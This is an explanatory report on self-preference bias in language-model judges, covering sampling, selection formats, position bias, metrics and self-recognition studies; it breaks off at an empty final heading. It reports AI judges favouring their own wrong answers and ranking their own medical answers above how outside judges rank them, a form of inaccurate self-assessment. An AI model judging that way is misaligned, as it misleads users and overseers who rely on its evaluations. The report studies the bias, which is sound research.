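# Self-preference when a language model chooses among its own sampled answers

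## Background: sampling several answers and letting the same model choose

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model, when it acts as a judge, to favour its own text more than the quality of the text warrants. Researchers usually look for it where a model's answer competes with an answer from another model or a person. In several recent systems for mathematics and programming, however, one model writes many answers to the same question and then decides which to keep. In this report, a candidate is one of several answers sampled for the same prompt, and a judge is a language model prompted to compare, rank, score or accept answers. Within-model selection means that the same model writes the candidates and judges them.

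### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it writes "all" here and produces the same string on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it writes "all" a little less than half the time.

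Temperature sets how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and lowers that of "that" to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95 and the result is close to greedy decoding, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Small differences between sampled answers grow because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Two solutions to an algebra problem may diverge at the third word, after which one uses factoring and the other uses substitution, and end with different numbers.

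The token probabilities also measure how familiar a text is to a model. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For long texts that product becomes inconveniently small, so people add up logarithms instead, and the sum is the answer's log-probability. Perplexity corrects for length. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the company behind a widely used model library, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

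PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Take two invented answers of three tokens each, which differ only in the second token.

| | Token probabilities | Product | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.16 | −1.83 | 1.84 |
| Answer B | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 3.68 |

A perplexity of 3.68 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it had to pick among 3.68 equally likely tokens. The one surprising token in B doubled the perplexity. Perplexity doesn't measure correctness, and that token may well be the right one. Answer A is the more typical of the two. A candidate's typicality is how probable it is under the model that wrote it, compared with that model's other candidates.

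Perplexity matters here because *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models tend to have lower perplexity on their own outputs, and that most judges rated low-perplexity text higher. Hugging Face warns that perplexities from different models are hard to compare because models tokenize text differently, but this problem doesn't arise when one model scores its own candidates.

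### Why people draw many answers and keep one

A model that usually fails at a problem may still succeed once in fifty tries. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, coverage for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. The projects' own test suites showed which attempts worked, so the model didn't have to choose among them.

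Mathematics problems in ordinary language have no such tests. On the MATH benchmark, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 82.9% coverage with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. The usual methods of picking an answer barely improved with the extra samples, at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. Newer models have long since passed these scores, but the gap between producing a right answer and identifying it among the samples is still the reason for asking a model to choose.

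The simplest way to choose is a majority vote over final answers. It works only where answers can match exactly, and it picks the answer the model gives most often. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, note that a model with a 45% chance of the right answer and a 46% chance of one particular wrong answer will lose the vote every time if it draws enough samples. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, give a more extreme example from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Of 200 solutions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote to one problem, 124 ended in the answer 1 and only one ended in 601, the correct answer. When the same model checked the solutions, it gave the one ending in 601 a score of 0.98 and those ending in 1 a score of 0.36. A judge can therefore pick out a rare correct answer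 that a majority vote would miss.

A developer could also train a separate reward model, a network that only scores answers. The four formats below need only the model that wrote the candidates.

### Four judging formats

The judge can compare candidates in pairs. In the knockout design of Chen and colleagues, a model writes N candidates, the software pairs them at random, and the model compares each pair K times. The candidate that wins most of the K comparisons goes through to the next round. Write p_gen for the chance that a candidate is correct and p_comp for the chance that one comparison between a correct and an incorrect candidate comes out right. If p_comp is above one half for every such pair, then

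P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp( −2K(p_comp − 0.5)² )

The first term is the risk that no candidate is correct, and the second is the risk that the tournament eliminates the correct ones. With p_gen at 0.1, p_comp at 0.7, 64 candidates and 100 comparisons per pair, the bound is about 0.3%, and the procedure takes about 6,400 calls to the model.

The argument depends on the condition on p_comp because repeating a comparison averages out only random errors. If the judge tends to pick a particular wrong answer, so that p_comp for that pair is below one half, more repetitions make the wrong result more likely. The same paper offers a league format, which ranks each candidate by its average win rate against random opponents. This format can still work when the judge favours the wrong answer in some pairs, provided that the model sometimes generates a correct answer with a higher average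 win rate than any incorrect one.

A judge can also see all the candidates at once and pick one. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sampled eight responses, at a temperature of 0.6 for one model and 1.0 for the other, put them into one prompt and asked the model for the most consistent response. With Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the method scored 90.2%, against 90.4% for a majority vote and 82.9% for a random pick. GSM8K accuracy fell with 16 responses in the prompt, perhaps because the model handled the longer prompt less well. Asking for the "most consistent" response rather than the "best" builds a preference for typical answers into the method, because the model is told to pick the answer that agrees with the others.

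Scoring each answer alone avoids long prompts. Zhao and colleagues had the model check each of 200 candidates up to 50 times and averaged the verdicts. When several candidates came within 0.05 of the top score, they used pairwise comparisons to choose among them. But nothing ensures that separate calls use the same scale, so an answer given eight out of ten may be no better than one given seven. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models scoring their own answers in isolation often gave high marks to plausible but wrong ones. Their alternative shows the model two of its answers together, asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each, and uses most of the comparisons on near-ties, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. It improved accuracy by up to 10% over isolated scoring.

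In the accept-or-reject format, the model writes one answer at a time, and the judge calls each correct or incorrect, without ranking them, until one passes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* at a temperature of 0.7 with at most ten attempts, keeping the last answer if none passed. They measured its value by verifier gain, which is the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers. If the judge also accepts 50% of the wrong answers (its false acceptance rate), then 73% of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is 13 percentage points. If it accepts 90% of the wrong answers, the gain is zero, however many times the loop runs.

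Working systems mix the formats. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a run on the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad in which one model wrote 256 proofs per problem, cut them to 16 in a knockout tournament and scored each remaining proof 32 times. The model selected a correct proof half the time. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a single model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. This system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

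NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad was close to within-model selection, but three differently trained versions of one model shared the work. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) that the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments, and ranked the finalists by the mean of 48 further scores. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. On the two problems it failed, the verifiers had credited proofs that the official graders gave only one point each.

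### Position bias and order swapping

Position bias, the tendency to choose by the order in which answers appear, is a problem for any format that shows a judge more than one answer. It was severe among early judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reversed the order of two summaries, and GPT-4 switched its preference to the other summary in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

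The order of the answers still affects newer judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of equal length, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In most settings the judge favoured the summary printed next to the source article, so moving the article could turn a preference for the first summary into one for the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text and GPT-4o-mini moderately favoured it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral.

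The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language models as judges, describes the common rule that two conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Panickssery and colleagues instead averaged the judge's confidence over the two orders. If a judge puts 0.8 on answer A when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, A's average is 0.6. Zarei and colleagues let the judge declare the summaries equal and made it reason through each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

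Swapping is harder with lists, since eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders. In the universal self-consistency experiments, accuracy barely changed across five random orders, though the model may not have picked the same response each time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when the judge ranked a list directly, and the least when it worked out pairwise preferences first.

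Position bias may be worse when all the candidates come from one model. Zarei and colleagues interpret it as a fallback for judges that see little difference in quality, and repeated samples from one model will often be close in quality. Their evidence is indirect, because the pairs on which verdicts flipped were barely more alike than the rest. Swapping the order removes only preferences for a position. A preference for A's wording is present in both orders, so it remains after averaging.

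### One's own answer against another's, and one's own answers against each other

Most evidence that judges favour themselves, from Panickssery and colleagues to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from comparing a model's own text with text from elsewhere. A judge might see its own summary of a news article beside another model's, both unlabelled. The two differ in authorship, and usually also in style, length and mistakes. Researchers can measure how much the judge overrates its own text, and then try to work out which of these differences is responsible.

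That comparison is unavailable in within-model selection because the same model wrote every candidate. The candidates still differ in how probable their phrasing is for the model and in whether they are right, and some of the wrong ones repeat an error the model makes often. In the AIME problem above, the judge had to choose between an answer the model had reached 124 times and one it had reached once.

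When a model chooses among its own answers, self-preference might cancel out because every candidate gets the same advantage, or it might still lead the model to prefer answers with its usual wording and errors over correct ones.

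## Measuring self-preference apart from answer quality

A model that answers well should often prefer its own answers. To find out whether it also overrates them, researchers need independent evidence of which answers were better. An answer key provides this evidence for questions with checkable answers. For summaries, advice and other open-ended text, researchers have to use human ratings or the judgments of other models, and the results then depend a good deal on the reference they choose.

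### Why a raw win rate misleads

Suppose a judge compares its own solutions with another model's on 100 mathematics problems. On every problem exactly one of the two solutions is right, and the judge has to pick one. The invented results look like this:

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solution right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Own solution wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

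The judge picks its own solution 88 times. A perfect judge would have done so 80 times, so the excess is only 8 points. Even those 8 points are the balance of two opposite errors, since the judge picked 12 of its own wrong solutions and passed over 4 of its own right ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the balance as

Bias = (1 − A) · H − A · (1 − L)

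Here A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, H is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is the probability that it votes against its own answer when that answer is better. In the example, the bias is 0.2 × 0.60 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. If the judge had passed over 12 of its right solutions instead of 4, the bias would be zero, but the judge would still pick its own solution in 12 of the 20 cases where that solution was wrong. Detecting harmful self-preference therefore requires looking at H.

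### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured this on tasks with checkable answers. They used three quantities:

- Self-preference ratio = own answer chosen / all comparisons
- Legitimate share = own answer chosen and right / own answer chosen
- Harmful rate = own answer chosen although wrong / own answer wrong and the other right

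The last two count only problems on which exactly one of the two answers is right. In the example above, the legitimate share is 76/88, or 86%, and the harmful rate is 12/20, or 60%. (The paper's own names are "legitimate self-preference ratio" and "harmful self-preference propensity".)

The eleven judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Keeping the opponents fixed matters because a judge that faced only weak ones would win more often and look more biased. The tasks were 500 problems from the MATH benchmark (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and the programming exercises in MBPP+, where answers are checked by running the code. The judges saw every pair in both orders and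 gave a one-letter verdict each time, with ties allowed. Opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

| | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of a model's task accuracy with its self-preference ratio | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.771 |
| Correlation of task accuracy with accuracy as a judge | 0.795 | 0.708 | 0.899 |
| Qwen2.5-72B: self-preference ratio | 55% | 52% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B: legitimate share | 97% | 84% | 85% |
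| Qwen2.5-72B: harmful rate | 86% | 73% | 63% |

Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, and they were also better at picking the right answer when only one was right. On MATH500, the largest Qwen and Llama models had legitimate shares of between 95% and 97% (the paper's text and appendix differ by about one percentage point). Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer themselves mostly because their answers are better.

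The same model can have a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86% because the two have different denominators. A judge might always vote for itself without looking at the answers. If it is wrong on 5 of the 100 problems that separate it from its opponent, its legitimate share is 95% and its harmful rate is 100%. A high legitimate share is therefore mainly evidence that a model is good at the task, and the harmful rate is a better guide to what happens when the model has made a mistake.

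That rate tended to rise with ability, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. There were exceptions, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which had a harmful rate of 34% on MATH500, compared with 64% for the weaker Gemma-2-27B. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is also less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted mean over seven opponents: 100% against five, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A strong model seldom fails a problem that a weak opponent solves, so some of the 100% figures are based on very few cases. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 examples for this model on MATH500.

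The paper also contrasts the 86% with the model's overall self-preference ratio of 55%. This comparison exaggerates the increase, because the overall ratio includes problems that both models solved, where a fair judge would often declare a tie. All these rates come from judges that gave their verdict immediately, and reasoning first lowered the rates.

### Random votes on problems the judge cannot solve

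The harmful rate has a further weakness, which doesn't depend on sample size. By definition, it covers only problems that the judge got wrong. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct. If it then chooses at random, its harmful rate will be 50%, even if it has no preference for its own text.

The control that Roytburg and colleagues propose, the evaluator quality baseline, keeps the problem and the opponent's right answer but replaces the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from a third model. The judge votes again. Its own text is now absent, while the problem is as hard as before. For each problem x, the difference is

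Δ(x) = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for the third model's wrong answer)

If several other models also got the problem wrong, the second term is an average over them. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the mean of Δ is above zero. To continue the example, if the judge picks its own wrong solution 60% of the time and the substitutes 50% of the time, self-preference accounts for only 10 of the 60 percentage points.

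They applied this to four earlier studies, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the uncertainty of the judges explained 89.6% of the measured effect. About half of the cases kept their statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. Individual results varied widely:

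| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Excess over the substitutes (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | +10.3 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval (general requests) | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
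| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

Qwen2.5-72B starts at 54.1% in this study, compared with 86% in the earlier one, at least partly because this study averaged the probabilities the judge assigned to each vote, while the earlier one counted final verdicts.

The reduction varied widely between judges. On MATH500 the mean reduction was 98.8%, but this includes several judges whose figure fell by more than 100%, becoming negative. They offset Qwen2.5-72B, whose figure fell from 54 points to 20. On MMLU the remaining excess in the Qwen2.5 family grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The control therefore removes most of the effect for weak judges and leaves a substantial part of it for strong ones, at least in this family. It also changes which models look worst. For example, on MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest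 raw rates of the eleven judges but the highest excess.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the substitute answers. Matching guarantees only that both answers lose to the same opponent, so they can still differ in quality. This matters little on mathematics, where both final answers are wrong, but it could matter a lot on news summaries. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which are all newer than GPT-4 and may simply have written better summaries. If GPT-4 voted for them for that reason, its −17.8 points would be a poor measure of bias against its own summaries.

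Roytburg and colleagues ran several checks. The judges' win rates were close to those of the models that supplied their substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. Results changed little when they left out models from the judge's own family, or when they used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, though the second restriction gave larger standard errors. They also found that the judge was about as uncertain when voting on its own wrong answer as on a substitute. This last check is weak because they measured uncertainty with entropy, which is the same whether a judge is 80% sure of its own answer or 80% sure of the other.

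The baseline tests whether the judge favours a wrong answer more when its own model wrote it. Someone who uses a model to choose among its own answers has a somewhat different concern, because a judge that votes at random between a right and a wrong candidate rejects the right one half the time, whoever wrote them. Subtracting the baseline removes these votes as mere uncertainty, but they still make within-model selection less accurate.

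### Human scores as the reference

Open-ended text has no answer key, and comparing a judge's scores with human scores can mistake leniency for self-preference, because some judges are lenient with all answers. A judge that gives its own answers 4.5 where people gave them 4 may also give everyone else's answers an extra half point.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate leniency from favouritism with a linear regression. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for each scoring criterion, it has the form

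judge's score = d + β · (human score) + γ · (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + λ · (1 if it comes from a sibling model) + error

The term d is the judge's general leniency, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The coefficient γ is self-preference, the extra credit the judge gives its own answers at a given human score, and λ is the extra credit it gives answers from other models in the same developer's family.

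A judge with d = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25 gives its own answer 0.65 and a rival's 0.40 when both have a human score of 0.5, so the bias is obvious. If its own answer has a human score of only 0.2, the judge gives that answer 0.41 and the rival's still 0.40. Someone who looked only at the judge's scores would then call it even-handed, although γ hasn't changed.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same models also judged the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness. The effects were small, around 0.02 for some models on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90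 and 1.0. But 0.02 was also about the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The method assumes that, apart from self-preference, the judge has the same preferences as people. If a judge favors a certain style more than people do, and also writes in that style, the regression will count the difference as self-preference. Adding answer length to the regression hardly changed the estimates, so length did not explain the measured self-preference. The human scores were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.28, although all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time.

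### Equal-quality pairs: judges that favour and disfavour themselves

All the judges discussed so far in this section date from 2024 or earlier. Studies of newer models disagree about whether judges favour their own answers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 general requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the twenty then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The measure is

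Self-preference = P(own answer wins in both orders) − P(designated answer wins in both orders, when neither is the judge's own)

The second term is necessary because even an impartial judge will change some of its verdicts with the order, so it will choose its own answer in both orders less than half the time. An impartial judge that is consistent on 80% of pairs would do so about 40% of the time, so for that judge only a rate above 40% suggests self-preference.

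LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, at −22.9 points (19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%). Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had a self-preference close to zero.

Four of the twenty judges did little better than chance when Yang and colleagues gave them pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, picking the better answer only 51% to 55% of the time. Two of the four, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, were built for long reasoning, and having to answer with a single letter may have lowered their accuracy. Excluding the seven judges that scored below 80% on this test leaves thirteen, of which six favoured themselves, five disfavoured themselves and two showed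 a self-preference near zero. Poor judging alone therefore doesn't explain why some models favour their own answers and others disfavour them.

### Rankings of medical answers: every judge favours itself

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found no such mixture. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that practising doctors had put to an online clinical service. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the authors' names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer, the study calculated

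Answer rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge whose model wrote it

The bias is the average rank that outside judges give a model's answer minus the rank the model gives it. Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. If outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. All the judges rank the same text, so writing well does not raise a model's score on this measure.

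The average was +1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26, and all eight judges had positive values. The table also gives each judge's raw win rate and score bias, which compares marks out of five in the same way.

| Judge | Answer rank bias | Score bias | Own answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
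| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three columns lead to different conclusions. Win rate makes Claude Opus 5 look like the most biased judge and the Qwen models look unbiased, but outside judges also ranked Opus first overall and the Qwen models last, and each Qwen model ranked its own answers slightly higher than the rest of the panel did. By score, GPT-5.6 Terra looks harsh on its own answers, but it ranked them more than two places higher than others did. Raw scores reflect both a judge's favouritism and its strictness, a problem that the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues addresses with a leniency term.

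Ranks limit how much self-preference can be measured when other judges already place a model's answers near the top. Opus put its own answer first almost every time, with a win rate of 99.4%, but outside judges put it at about 2.0 on average, so its measured bias could hardly have exceeded one place. GPT-5.6 Sol could show a larger bias, since the figures imply that the other judges placed its answers at about 4.7 on average, while it placed them at about 1.7. Ranks also slightly overstate self-preference, because an outside judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, including the one under study. If every judge does this, about an eighth of the 1.22 places comes from the outside judges' favouritism, which leaves roughly 1.07.

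The bias persisted under several changes to the setup. Without the scoring criteria, it was +1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, it was between +0.53 and +0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09. The study lacks a check by doctors. A judge that disagrees with the other seven about its own answer may occasionally be right, though this is hard to believe of all eight models at once.

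### How both results can arise

The studies conflict partly because they used different judges. OpenAI models showed the two largest biases in the medical study, but Yang and colleagues left GPT and Gemini models out of their test because they had used models from OpenAI and Google to score quality. The Qwen judges favored their own answers in both studies. The results conflict most for Claude. Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points in one study, while its successors Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had biases of +0.65 and +0.97 places in the other. Both findings could be correct, since the models and tasks were different.

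The equal-quality measure can be negative even when a judge has no bias against its own answers, because it counts an answer as chosen only if it wins in both orders. For example, on pairs containing its own answer, a judge might consistently pick that answer 20% of the time, consistently pick the other 20% of the time, and change its verdict with the order in the remaining 60%. This judge favors neither side, but if it is consistent on 84% of pairs by other models, its baseline is 42% and the formula gives −22 points. The two rates reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fit this pattern as well as they fit a real preference for other models' answers. In the medical study, by contrast, the judge had to rank every answer, and shuffling made order effects largely average out.

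The definition of equal quality is another possible source of error. The two scoring models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave scores more than 0.25 apart on just over half of the individual answers, a gap larger than the margin for calling two answers equal. Three human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set. If the scoring models slightly overrate Claude's answers, those answers will be paired with ones that are actually better, and a fair Claude judge will seem to disfavour itself. The medical study could have a similar error because its reference is also a group of models, but its seven outside judges come from all four developers.

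Neither design removes a judge's preference for its own style. Yang and colleagues present their baseline as a way to subtract general preferences for length or style. But in pairs of other models' answers, either answer may be the designated one, so a preference for bullet points raises the rate for some pairs and lowers it for others, and the average doesn't change. If the judge writes in bullet points, that preference still shows up as self-preference. The same is true of answer rank bias.

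A third study, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), compared judges with people as well as with other models. It collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and tested whether judges chose answers from their own model or its relatives more often than both the annotators and a set of control judges did. They did so in nine of twelve combinations of judge and author, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The exceptions included GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of its relative GPT-4 by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B, which slightly disfavoured its own. The average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for how natural an answer sounded, but only 1.7 for safety, where the annotators had called nearly 95% of the pairs a tie.

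## Do models recognise their own text, and does recognition cause the favouritism?

Some judges still favour their own answers after researchers control for quality. One possible reason is that they recognise their own writing and rate it higher as a result. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by other models or people. Researchers usually test it by showing a model one text and asking whether it wrote it, or by showing it two and asking which one it wrote.

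Recognition and preference can occur separately. A model might reliably pick out its own summaries and still judge them fairly. A model might also favour its own summaries without knowing who wrote them, for example because it both writes and prefers short sentences. Recognition causes the favouritism only if the judge rates a text higher because it classes the text as its own. In that case, changing the apparent author should change the rating even when the text stays the same.

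Models' texts differ enough for recognition to be possible. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that separate classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, but studies disagree about whether models can recognise their own text.

### Training a judge to recognise itself

The claim that recognition causes the favouritism goes back to Panickssery and colleagues, who took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets: XSUM, where a summary is one sentence, and CNN/DailyMail, where it is a few short highlights. They had Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise the articles. The datasets already included summaries written by people.

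In the pairwise test, a model received an article, a summary it had written and a summary from another source, and was asked which summary was its own. A separate prompt asked which one it preferred. The score is the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. In the single-text test, the model answered yes or no when asked whether it had written a summary, or rated the summary from one to five.

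GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones, and GPT-3.5 was poor at distinguishing its own from GPT-4's. When the models were shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 had any real ability to recognise its own, and even GPT-4 usually classified its own summaries as someone else's.

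Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means that they trained the models further on examples of one task. The task was to pick out the model's own summary, with 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer at random, or to answer "1" every time. Some of the results for GPT-3.5 were:

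| Extra training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Own summary, 500 XSUM articles | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Own summary, 500 CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Longer summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| More vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
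| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Although the training covered only recognition, preference rose about as much as recognition did, including on the dataset that the model had not trained on. The two scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other, and the controls fell on the same line. The effect was clearest for GPT-3.5. The paper's summary also reports over 90% accuracy for Llama 2 after training, but in its tables Llama 2's average recognition score is at most 0.79 after training on 500 articles.

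### What the correlation leaves open

The control results also suggest a less interesting explanation, that the models may have kept answering as they were trained to, even when the question changed. The prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical, with an article, two summaries and a request to answer "1" or "2". After training on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 gave its own summary a score of 0.17 for authorship and 0.19 for preference, although this training had nothing to do with either. It may have kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was. Similarly, a model trained to pick out its own summary could have kept doing so when asked for the better one. The copies that always answered "1" add no support, because averaging over the two orders puts them at 0.5 on both measures.

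Swapping labels is a more direct test because it changes neither the model nor the text. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's score for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's scores barely changed on either dataset. Labels can therefore reverse a model's preference, but GPT-4 still chose its own CNN/DailyMail summaries when they were labelled as another source's.

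The paper describes its results as evidence for the causal hypothesis and says that proof would need tools for examining the mechanism inside a model. It also notes that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, controlling for wordiness removes part of the recognition being studied. Models that recognise themselves better show more self-preference, but this doesn't establish that a judge chose a particular summary because it recognised the summary as its own. A later paper, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference in cases of harmful self-preference, but this doesn't establish that recognition caused a particular choice either.

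Self-recognition could correlate with self-preference without causing it, in at least two ways. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, suggest that a model may treat a certain style as good and therefore write in it, as a person might imitate an admired author. The model would then prefer its own text because of the style. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing the work of Panickssery and colleagues, proposed that a judge in effect answers the question again and compares each candidate with its new answer. Two answers from the same model agree more often than answers from different models, so the judge approves of its own more often.

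### Claiming the best answer

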